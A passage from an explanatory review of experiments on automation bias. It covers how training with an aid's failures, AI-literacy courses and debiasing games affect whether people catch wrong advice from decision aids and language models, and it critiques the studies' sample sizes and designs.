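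A sensible explanation is that the students had seen the aid misdiagnose faults but had not seen it overlook one, so they had no new reason to distrust its silence. Research on warning systems distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions when it is silent), and false alarms and missed alarms may affect them differently. Earlier work by Muir and Moray suggested instead that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. Bahner and colleagues say the exploratory result has no clear-cut interpretation, and with 12 people in a group, a modest change could have gone undetected. They therefore ran the companion experiment on missed alarms.

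### From students to professionals

The effect on checking was probably large in this experiment. With 12 people per group, a difference reaches significance on the usual two-sided test only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average member of one group above about 80% of the other. But significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the true effect, because a modest effect reaches significance only when chance inflates it. A manager planning a course should expect a smaller gain than these students showed.

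Engineering students are a reasonable stand-in for newly hired control-room operators. They understand valves and flow rates, and the researchers in this line of work trained them thoroughly. In the missed-alarm experiment, participants spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand before they got the aid, whereas Skitka's students had about five minutes of practice. Students are a worse stand-in for people who have used an aid for years.

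One reason is that experienced operators already have a long record by which to judge the aid. For a new user, two failures in ten cases are most of what she knows about it. Suppose instead that an operator has watched it give 2,000 diagnoses, all correct as far as she could tell. By the same rule of succession, the ten training cases would raise her estimate of the failure rate from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 670. Her estimate triples, as the students' did, but it is still so low that she could reasonably carry on as before. Failure exposure should therefore do much more for beginners than for veterans if it works by teaching people how often the aid fails. If it works because a failure is memorable, veterans might benefit as well. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

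A veteran also has a reason to discount the failures altogether. In the experiment, students used the same aid in training and in the test, so its mistakes in training were real evidence about its reliability. When an instructor scripts two wrong diagnoses for a training day, they aren't evidence of how often the installed aid fails. An operator may conclude, correctly, that the aid in her control room does not fail twice in ten cases, and decide that the exercise is irrelevant to her work. Replaying mistakes that the installed aid has actually made would be harder to dismiss, though the experiment did not test this.

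The abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey co-wrote two years after the journal article, states that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is consistent with the 2008 result. Simple practice means more time with an aid that mostly works, which reinforces the confirming loop, while failure exposure is practice chosen to interrupt that loop. But the review's finding does suggest that doing the job has not already given experienced staff the equivalent of this training.

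The students were tested in only one session, so we don't know whether they would have checked as carefully a month later. The simulator also gave unusually good feedback. When a student accepted a wrong diagnosis, the 60-second repair ended without a success message, and she still had to deal with the fault. Much professional work provides no such signal. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong suggestion on a training case will believe she did well unless the instructor shows her the biopsy result, so a course for radiologists would have to include that feedback.

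## How far does practice with failures protect, and for how long?

Practising with an aid's failures seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure they practised on. The encouraging results come from tests held within hours of the failure. In the one experiment with a week's delay before testing, people who had trained on missed alarms were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Training on missed alarms

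In their companion experiment with the spacecraft simulator, Bahner and colleagues tested practice with missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses.

The analysis covered 23 engineering students, all of whom had been told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Each student dealt with ten faults in training. For one group, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten, though every diagnosis it gave was correct. After each 20-minute unit, an experimenter compared the faults these students had written down with the real ones, so every student learned of any missed alarm. The other group practised with an aid that raised an alarm for every fault.

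The test took place on the same day, lasted 100 minutes, and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Trained on missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute with no alarm showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Errors at the first missed alarm | 2 of 11 (18%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Errors at the second missed alarm | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
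| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The published percentages imply these counts, which leave out two of the 12 warned students at the first missed alarm and three at the second. Bahner and colleagues do not explain why. The main result would hold even if both students left out at the first missed alarm had caught the fault. The comparison would then be 67% against 18%, which is still statistically significant (p is about 0.04).

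In this study, which assigned people to groups at random, exposure to failures reduced errors. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because each group had only about ten people, and the true difference could be from roughly 20 to 80 percentage points. The training on wrong diagnoses had led to more checking but no demonstrable drop in errors.

It is also unclear why the training worked. The trained students looked at the readings more often, which could explain the effect, but the difference only just reached significance. Students who caught the first missed alarm had not looked significantly more often than those who didn't. Perhaps the training taught students what an unannounced fault looks like, so they noticed more in the same number of glances.

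The training did not protect students against wrong diagnoses from the aid. Seventeen of the 23 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, every student had fresh evidence that the aid was unreliable, because it had failed to raise an alarm for two faults during the test, including the one immediately before.

That timing does make the groups harder to compare, because the warned students had also experienced missed alarms before they saw the wrong diagnosis. But the figures for checking diagnoses come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed for anyone in the test, and they show no carry-over either. An experiment this small could have missed a modest carry-over.

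Bahner and colleagues regard this selectivity as a good sign, because people who can tell a weak function from a sound one can trust each appropriately. But they conclude that training has to include failures of every function the aid performs. That is manageable for an aid that only raises alarms and names faults. A language model that summarises a patient's notes, suggests a diagnosis and drafts a prescription can fail in many more ways, and a trainer could not rehearse them all.

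The warned group's error rate fell from 80% at the first missed alarm to 22% at the second, about the same as the trained group's. An easier second fault probably doesn't explain the drop, because the trained students did equally well on both. One failure during use seems to have taught the warned students about as much as the training had taught the others.

On this evidence, the training saved people from their first mistake and made little difference after that. Whether it is worth the time depends on how serious the first mistake would be and whether people would find out about it. An airline would pay for a day in the simulator to avoid one missed engine fire, while an office that uses software to flag duplicate invoices might not. In AutoCAMS, a student made an omission error if she had not responded by the time a reading left its target range, so the fault soon became hard to overlook.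 A radiologist often gets no such sign, so training might be her only chance to experience a failure and know it.

### One early failure, and the two hours after it

Reichenbach and colleagues studied this kind of learning on the job with 88 engineering students. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and passed a skills test on another day. The aid was always right while they were learning to use it, though the researchers warned them to cross-check every diagnosis.

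In the working session that followed, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis on the first fault. Students in both halves worked through a run of either five correct diagnoses (half an hour of work) or 20 (two hours) before the aid gave a final wrong one. The table shows how many in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Early failure | No early failure |
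|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) |
| 20 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Both | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |

The overall difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Reichenbach and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03 from a chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives 0.049. If one more student in the early-failure group had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would not have been significant on either test.

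Nearly all of the benefit also comes from students who worked for only half an hour. Among those who worked for two hours, the early failure made a difference of one person. Reichenbach and colleagues found that the number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect on errors, but that comparison combines people who had and had not met an early failure, so it could not show whether protection wore off. The counts are too small to establish that it did, since chance could plausibly produce this pattern, but they don't support the claim that it lasted two hours either.

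The researchers tracked trust and checking over time in the two-hour groups. Trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, though not to the level of students who had seen no failure. Students who had met the early failure also checked more, opening 97.4% of the readings they needed compared with 92.0% for the others. Unlike the drop in trust, this gap showed no sign of shrinking during the session.

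Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects what people do for longer than it affects how much they trust the aid. Their data support this, at least over two hours. A trust questionnaire would therefore be a poor way to decide when staff need a refresher, because trust can return to its old level while people are still checking carefully.

They also argue that the persistent checking reduced the chance of an error. That is much less certain, because they measured the persistence in the group with two errors and the group with three, and both were already checking almost everything. The extra five percentage points of checking may have made little difference.

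Another puzzle is that the students who never met an early failure did not check less as the session went on. A run of 20 correct diagnoses should drive Parasuraman and Manzey's confirming loop, and these students' trust did rise over most of the run. Either two hours is too short for the loop to affect behaviour, or people who have just spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand are slow to give up the habit.

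### How large an experiment would have to be

The usual target in planning an experiment is an 80% chance of detecting the effect, if it is real, at the two-sided 5% significance level. When the outcome is an error that each person either makes or doesn't, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates with and without the early failure. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With Reichenbach and colleagues' rates of 0.045 and 0.204,

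$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.043 + 0.162)}{0.159^2} \approx 64$$

An experiment would therefore need about 64 people in each group, or about 76 for the stricter exact test. Reichenbach and colleagues had 44. The original training study had 12, and an effect of this size would reach significance only about one time in 20 with groups that small, so the study's failure to find fewer errors is almost no evidence against failure exposure.

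Even 64 is probably too few, because that figure is based on the true effect being as large as the observed one, which is optimistic for a result that only just reached significance. If the early failure prevented half as many errors as observed, lowering the error rate from 20.4% to about 12.5%, an experiment would need about 340 people in each group.

Researchers would normally get round this problem by testing each person many times, as Skitka did with six wrong directives per crew. That works badly here because each failure in the test also gives participants practice with failures. In the missed-alarm experiment, the difference between the groups had disappeared by the second failure. Each participant therefore provides only one clean observation after hours of training, which helps explain why the experiments are so small. Recruiting 128 students for three sessions each would be laborious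 but feasible, while finding 128 radiologists with the time would be much harder.

### Three routes to a wrong decision

More checking prevents an error only if the check changes the person's mind. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examines why a check sometimes fails to do so. The second of its two experiments is the 2010 experiment with 88 students, not a replication of it.

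The other experiment had 56 students. Fourteen diagnosed every fault by hand, and 42 used one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair work they took over. When the aid was right, the students using it identified nearly 100% of the faults correctly, compared with 91% for those working by hand, and they were faster.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. The version of the aid made no significant difference. Of the 14 students who diagnosed the same fault by hand, only one got it wrong, so the fault was not especially difficult. Good training and an explicit warning to check the aid's diagnoses were evidently not enough to protect many of the aided students, who had never seen the aid fail.

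Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. To find out what had happened in such cases, the researchers in the 88-student experiment stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, asked her which readings she had opened and what those readings showed, and compared her answers with the log file. The 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis fell into three groups.

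- Six had made an incomplete check. They had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had looked without taking in what they saw. They had opened every necessary reading but could not report the contents correctly. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was in fact much lower.
- One had discounted the evidence. He had opened everything and could report that the readings contradicted the aid, but he followed it anyway and could give no clear reason.

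Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall everything they had checked, so the questions were not too hard in general. Poor recall was much more common among students who had checked fully and still got the diagnosis wrong.

Manzey and colleagues compare looking at information without taking it in to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. The timing data from the experiment with 56 students fit this idea. While the aid was right, students who would later catch the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down, presumably because they noticed something was wrong. The others went through the readings at their usual pace.

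But recall is imperfect evidence of what someone noticed. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so the three students may have filled in the value they expected, much as the airline pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulator study "remembered" signs of a fire. Or they may have read the value hastily and assumed it fit the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues consider this unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Either way, opening more readings would not have helped these students.

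This limits what training can achieve if it only makes people check more. The table shows the number of errors that followed an incomplete check, the only errors that complete checking could have prevented.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | After an incomplete check | After a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, missed alarms | 17 of 23 | about 14 | about 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues, three versions of the aid | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
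| Reichenbach and colleagues, early failure | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

In the missed-alarm experiment, incomplete checks were the main problem. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. In the two later experiments, getting everyone to check completely would have prevented at most about half of the errors.

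Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured checking. In the earlier work they scored students against all the readings relevant to a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues added a shorter list of the readings that were strictly necessary. As their students gained experience with the aid, they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Some of the decline on the older measure may therefore be people learning to check efficiently rather than growing complacent.

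Students skipped even necessary checks more often when those checks took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the steps when a diagnosis needed only two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the controls and watch how the system responded. Most of the shortfall came from students with the most automated version of the aid, who tended to open the readings and skip the adjustments. People may skip more checks in jobs where each one takes far longer.

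Each route probably needs a different remedy. Experiencing a failure gives people a reason to complete their checks. People who look at the readings without taking them in might do better if they had to write down what each one showed before accepting the diagnosis, though none of these experiments tested that. Discounting was too rare to study here, with only one case among 88 students.

### After a week, and in ordinary work

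Most of these tests took place within hours of the training, but Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) waited a week. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. During training, some had an aid that was always right, some had one that gave wrong diagnoses, and some had one that missed faults. In the test, everyone spent three hours with an aid that failed in both ways.

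People who had trained on missed alarms were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues found the same on the day of training, so the narrowness of the protection is probably not temporary. Across the whole experiment, wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed alarms. The training had created differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test, which suggests that a few hours of new experience with an aid can outweigh what people learned about it the week before.

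The experiment is weaker evidence on whether useful protection lasts a week. Its 45 participants were divided among three kinds of training, so each group would have had about 15 people, far too few to reliably detect an effect on errors as large as the one Reichenbach and colleagues observed.

A different approach is to have people practise good habits without waiting for the aid to fail. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge the movement patterns of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid. Afterwards, they could choose how much evidence to collect and when to turn the aid on.

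The habit carried over only in part. Once participants had a choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required. They still performed better than in trials without the aid, and Patton and colleagues consider such short exposures a promising way to train people. But the comparison with unaided trials cannot separate the benefit of the training from that of having the aid. The experiment covered both people who use an aid too little and people who check too little, so better overall performance does not show that anyone became better at catching wrong advice.

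A week away from the aid is also an easier test than a week of using it. During a break, a person may forget what she learned, but she doesn't gain new reasons to stop checking, as she does at work each time the aid is right. The longest run of successes after a failure in these experiments was 20. The clerk in the earlier example would reach that in a day and then work about nine more days, on average, before the next failure. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of experience develop over months and years in real jobs, and that it is difficult to judge how compressing them into a few hours has affected the results. Researchers have followed people for longer after general debiasing training, but that training does not involve an aid that fails.

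Some aids fail so rarely that a user may never see another failure after training. A slide presentation published by the US National Academies describes a "black swan" failure that occurs in 0.1% of the population and that the typical user never experiences. Training for such an aid would be useful only if its effect lasted for the rest of the user's career.

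## Does AI-literacy training protect professionals from wrong AI advice?

Professionals trained in AI literacy can still be misled by wrong AI advice. In a 2025 trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course scored about 14 percentage points lower when the AI's advice contained errors on half of their cases. The trial cannot show whether training made this drop smaller, because every physician in it had been trained. The few experiments that compare trained and untrained people have mostly used students, and their results conflict.

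AI-literacy training is attractive because, unlike failure exposure, it doesn't have to cover every mistake a language model might make. Its lesson may be hard to apply, though. Sánchez suggests that fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the content warrants, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the 2025 trial, described in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. Their 20 hours of training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's entry rules required hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation, according to MedPath's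 copy of the registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each one, alongside the usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. They intended the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but detectable by a trained doctor.

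Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. For each case, participants listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, named the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The choice of most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer and 9 if it was only reasonable, while every other item earned at most 1 point. If each of the three diagnoses carried one point for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence, the maximum was 30 points, and the choice of most likely diagnosis accounted for 60% of it.

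The team's earlier registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the most likely diagnosis only 2 points, or about 9% of the total on the same reading. The team was still recruiting when it registered the new weights, so it did not choose them after seeing the full results. But the change means that the trial's two outcomes, the overall score and the accuracy of the top diagnosis, measure much the same thing, so the second adds little confirmation to the first.

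| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures come from the preprint. The adjusted differences are somewhat larger than the unadjusted differences of 11.6 and 14.4 points, so the exact size of the effect depends partly on the statistical model. With or without adjustment, the effect is larger than the 8 points the team designed the trial to detect.

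The averages also understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group got unaltered advice on three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the overall score on the other three must have fallen by about 23 points (using the plain gap) or 28 (using the adjusted one). About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial for doctors. Advice can't mislead a physician who doesn't read it, so the drop on a flawed case was probably about 33 to 40 points among those who did.

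The preprint's conclusion that all of this drop was automation bias is less clear. As in the mammography experiment, no group worked without the AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice. Suppose a physician would get a hard case right 60% of the time by herself and 90% of the time with a correct recommendation. If she recognised a wrong recommendation as worthless and relied on her own judgement, she would still do 30 percentage points worse than a colleague who had received a correct one, even though the AI had not misled her. Still, part of the drop probably was automation bias, since the errors were meant to be ones that doctors could catch and the physicians were free to use other sources.

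### What an untrained group would add

All the physicians had taken the course, which strengthens the trial in one respect, because the result can't be explained by their not knowing that language models make mistakes. An employer whose main safeguard is an AI-literacy certificate should therefore expect wrong advice to keep causing wrong diagnoses.

The result doesn't show whether the course helped, did nothing or did harm. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 10, it made the loss larger.

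Other trials with physicians in Pakistan share this limit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial, run from December 2024 to May 2025, in which all 60 participants received training before they were assigned to groups. The 72 physicians in the Lahore team's later trial of a behavioural nudge had all had AI training too. Comparing these physicians' scores with those of untrained doctors elsewhere would not solve the problem, because doctors who complete a long course on AI are probably keener on it, and perhaps more diligent, than those who don't.

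A trial with four groups could answer the question. Researchers would randomly assign half the physicians to take the course. They would then give correct advice to half of those who took it and half of those who didn't, give wrong advice to the rest, and compare the four groups' average scores.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $A$ | $B$ | $A - B$ |
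| Trained | $C$ | $D$ | $C - D$ |

The effect of training on the loss is then

$$(A - B) - (C - D)$$

The Lahore trial gives values for the bottom row, with $C$ at 84.9% and $D$ at 73.3%, although its "wrong advice" group saw errors in only half of its cases. The values for the top row are missing.

A smaller loss would not be enough to show that the course had worked. Suppose the untrained physicians scored 85% with correct advice and 65% with wrong advice, while the trained ones scored 75% and 65%. The loss would have halved, from 20 points to 10, but only because the trained physicians were worse at using correct advice. They would be no better at handling wrong advice. A successful course would raise $D$ above $B$ and leave $C$ at least as high as $A$, so the researchers would have to publish all four averages.

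The trial would not have to be enormous. The preprint's interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points for the loss among 44 physicians. If a four-group trial were equally precise for each physician, the total number it would need for an 80% chance of detecting a training effect of $\delta$ points is roughly

$$N \approx 88\left(\frac{11.5}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A trial would need about 60 physicians to detect the benefit if the course had halved the loss, from 28 points to 14. It would need about 240 if the course had removed a third of the loss, from 21 points to 14, and about 530 if it had removed a quarter. These numbers are optimistic because they depend on the preprint's interval being accurate, but a large benefit from a 20-hour course should be fairly easy to detect. The untrained half could still take the course after the test.

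### A lecture, then a chatbot

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much shorter exercise for medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. The 185 second-year students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then worked through a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot, ranking the possible diagnoses before they had access to the chatbot and again afterwards. They also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

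The students used the chatbot shortly after learning about its limitations. On average, their rankings became more accurate. Accuracy improved for 65 students, stayed the same for 94 and worsened for 26, nearly three in ten of those whose accuracy changed.

This pilot compared each student's answers before and after using the chatbot. It did not compare students who had heard the lecture with students who hadn't, so it can't show whether the lecture had any effect. The chatbot's effect is also uncertain, because some students might have improved their ranking just by thinking about the case again. Hayden and colleagues emphasise that the students with the lowest initial scores improved most. That could mean that weaker students benefit most from AI, but people who do unusually badly on a first attempt tend to do better on a second one anyway.

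Hayden and colleagues also conclude that students did not seem able to tell helpful influence from harmful influence. Their evidence is that students who got worse and students who got better both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. But the students were rating only how much the AI had influenced them, not whether the influence was helpful. A student who changed her ranking because of the chatbot and said so was answering correctly, whether her score rose or fell. To test whether students can recognise harmful advice, the researchers would have to ask them which of the chatbot's suggestions they thought were wrong.

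The exercise is probably more useful as a teaching method than as evidence. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining foundational teaching with practice on cases and a discussion led by a tutor. In the discussion, the tutor could tell trainees when they have been wrong, feedback that trainees also received in the missed-alarm training in the spacecraft simulator.

### Trials that randomise the training

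None of these medical studies compared trained with untrained people. In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues reported that clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. This is one reason to expect training to help clinicians, but it is a correlation, and matching the recommendation is only a mistake when the recommendation is wrong. Clinicians who know a lot about machine learning may also be more confident in their own field, and a course would not necessarily build that confidence.

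Early experiments with short texts were encouraging. Chiang and Yin reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice after reading a brief warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which suggests that readers became more selective and not just more suspicious.

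Puppart and Aru (2025) summarise all three of these findings in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, but their own similar test, with a real language model, had a different result. They randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of secondary school to read one of two texts. The control text was a short general description of ChatGPT. The literacy text also explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, described its main limitations and risks, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips on using it well. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the literacy text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

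They then attempted eight mathematical puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong but looked plausible at first sight. For each puzzle, the students decided whether to use ChatGPT's solution and, if they declined, chose an answer themselves from four options.

| | Literacy text (19 students) | Control text (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT's solution when it was wrong | 48.7% | 55.9% |
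| Declined it when it was correct | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Over-reliance fell by 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But with so few students, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, so the paper's title overstates the result. The experiment did not find that the text reduces over-reliance, but it can't rule out a benefit as large as that of Skitka's bias briefing.

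Under-reliance rose by 18 points, which is statistically significant, but the interval is also wide, from roughly 2 to 33 points. Students who had read the literacy text used both correct and wrong ChatGPT solutions less often, and the drop was larger for the correct ones. One measure of selectivity is the gap between the share of correct solutions a group used and the share of wrong ones. That gap was 25 points in the control group (81% of correct solutions and 56% of wrong ones) and 14 or 15 points in the literacy group (63% and 49%). On these averages, the text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT's solutions and, if anything, worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

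Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the four options that a student saw after declining it. A student who declined a correct solution to work out the puzzle herself could therefore no longer choose the right answer, and she was counted as under-reliant. Some of the apparent under-reliance may have come from students who wanted to check the answer themselves. The researchers also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the literacy text. Dropping the least careful readers from only that group should have made the text look more effective, so the lack of a clear benefit is a little more informative.

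The text may also have failed to teach the most relevant lesson, which is what ChatGPT's limitations are. Students who had read it felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a few minutes' reading protects people than of whether knowing an AI's limitations does.

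Students who declined a wrong solution from ChatGPT usually still got the puzzle wrong. Across both groups, they declined wrong solutions 69 times and then solved the puzzle correctly 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They could often tell that something was wrong, or at least chose not to trust the solution, but most of them could not do the mathematics, and lessons about AI do not help with that. Physicians are better placed than these students because they have been trained to make diagnoses themselves, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the students' results to them.

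TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that became less accurate during the task. Urging general scepticism did not improve people's performance either, and tended to make it worse. Peters and Scharlau tested an instruction rather than a training course, but their result fits the idea that people need to know which advice to doubt.

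A longer, more practical course might teach that. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils discussed faulty answers together. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

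| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who had attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher marks for their own answers. Unlike the Estonian students, they seem to have become more selective, since they rejected more of the poor prompts while still accepting nearly as many good ones. But the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between good and poor prompts, so this pattern could be due to chance.

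The workshop study is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, but their main statistical models treated pupils as if they had been assigned individually. Pupils in one class share teachers and habits, so the results are less certain than the published tests indicate. The researchers also compared follow-up questions and judgements of the answers only where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. The workshop group accepted fewer poor prompts, so the two groups were not judging quite the same set of answers.

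The outcomes are also only loosely related to automation bias. A pupil who asks a chatbot a second question is still relying on the chatbot, so this is not verification in the sense used for the flight and spacecraft tasks. Clerc and colleagues explicitly excluded checking facts against outside sources from both the workshop and the measures. A doctor who has learned to write better prompts may get better advice on average, but she still needs some other way to find out when a clear answer to a good prompt is wrong.

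The two school studies differ in too many ways to show why the French result was more encouraging. The French pupils had two hours of training, practised on real outputs and could question the chatbot, whereas the Estonian students had four minutes, read a text and could only accept or decline a screenshot. Practice is a plausible reason for the better result, since exposure to failures improved checking in the spacecraft simulator. But the Lahore physicians had ten times as much training as the French pupils, also with hands-on practice, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

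Neither school study supports using a questionnaire to judge whether such a course has worked. In Estonia, students who felt better informed about the wise use of ChatGPT rejected more of its correct solutions. In France, pupils' answers about their attitudes to AI and their own thinking habits did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they did on the problems.

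## Can people be trained out of anchoring, and does the training reach the job?

Short courses seem to reduce anchoring on test questions, and the benefit may last about three months, but the evidence is weak. The best evidence that debiasing training changes decisions outside a bias test comes from graduate students and concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. None of the anchoring courses discussed here tested people on advice from a machine, and none of the automation-bias training experiments covered so far counted errors in ordinary work.

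### How researchers measure anchoring

A single judgement cannot reveal anchoring, because nobody knows what the person would have said without the first number. Researchers therefore ask two groups to estimate the same quantity, after showing one group a high anchor and the other a low one. The anchoring index is the difference between the groups' average estimates, divided by the difference between the anchors:

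$$K = \frac{\bar{E}_{\text{high}} - \bar{E}_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

Suppose buyers who see an asking price of £9,000 value a used car at £7,800 on average, while buyers who see £6,000 value it at £6,600. The valuations differ by £1,200 and the asking prices by £3,000, so the index is 0.4. The index would be 0 if the asking price had no effect and 1 if the valuations differed by as much as the asking prices.

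When people give an estimate both before and after seeing advice, researchers can calculate a weight for each person instead. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this measure, the weight of advice, as

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI's figure of 50% and settles on 40% has moved half of the way, so her weight is 0.5.

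The two measures are closely related. If everyone moves the same share $w$ of the way from their initial opinion $I$ towards the number they see, $A$, each final estimate is $(1-w)I + wA$. Random assignment makes the two groups' initial opinions about equal on average, so they cancel out in the difference between the groups' average estimates, and the index is about $w$.

However, a good score depends on where the number came from. People should ignore a number from a roulette wheel, which would give an index of 0, but they would lose useful information if they ignored one from a competent adviser. Most anchoring research uses numbers that people should give little or no weight, so a course that lowers the index in those experiments has not necessarily taught people how to use advice.

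### An hour's game and a half-hour video

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the best-known anchoring training as part of a programme to reduce biases in intelligence analysis. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, each comparing a computer game of about an hour with a 30-minute video. One experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking you are less biased than your peers) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character when circumstances may be responsible). The other covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case) and social projection (assuming that others think as you do).

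The video on anchoring defined each bias, gave examples and suggested ways to counter it, such as considering alternative anchors. In the game, players tried to clear their employer of a criminal charge and faced decisions designed to bring out the biases. After each level they received definitions, personal feedback on how biased they had been, and practice questions, with extra questions for those who kept giving biased answers.

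In this experiment, 238 people completed the laboratory session, and 192 of them also took an online test 12 weeks later. They answered different questions each time. The table shows how much each bias fell from its level before training. The figures are standardised, and they appear to be the average fall divided by the spread of individual changes.

| Bias | Game, same day | Game, 12 weeks | Video, same day | Video, 12 weeks |
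|---|---|---|---|---|
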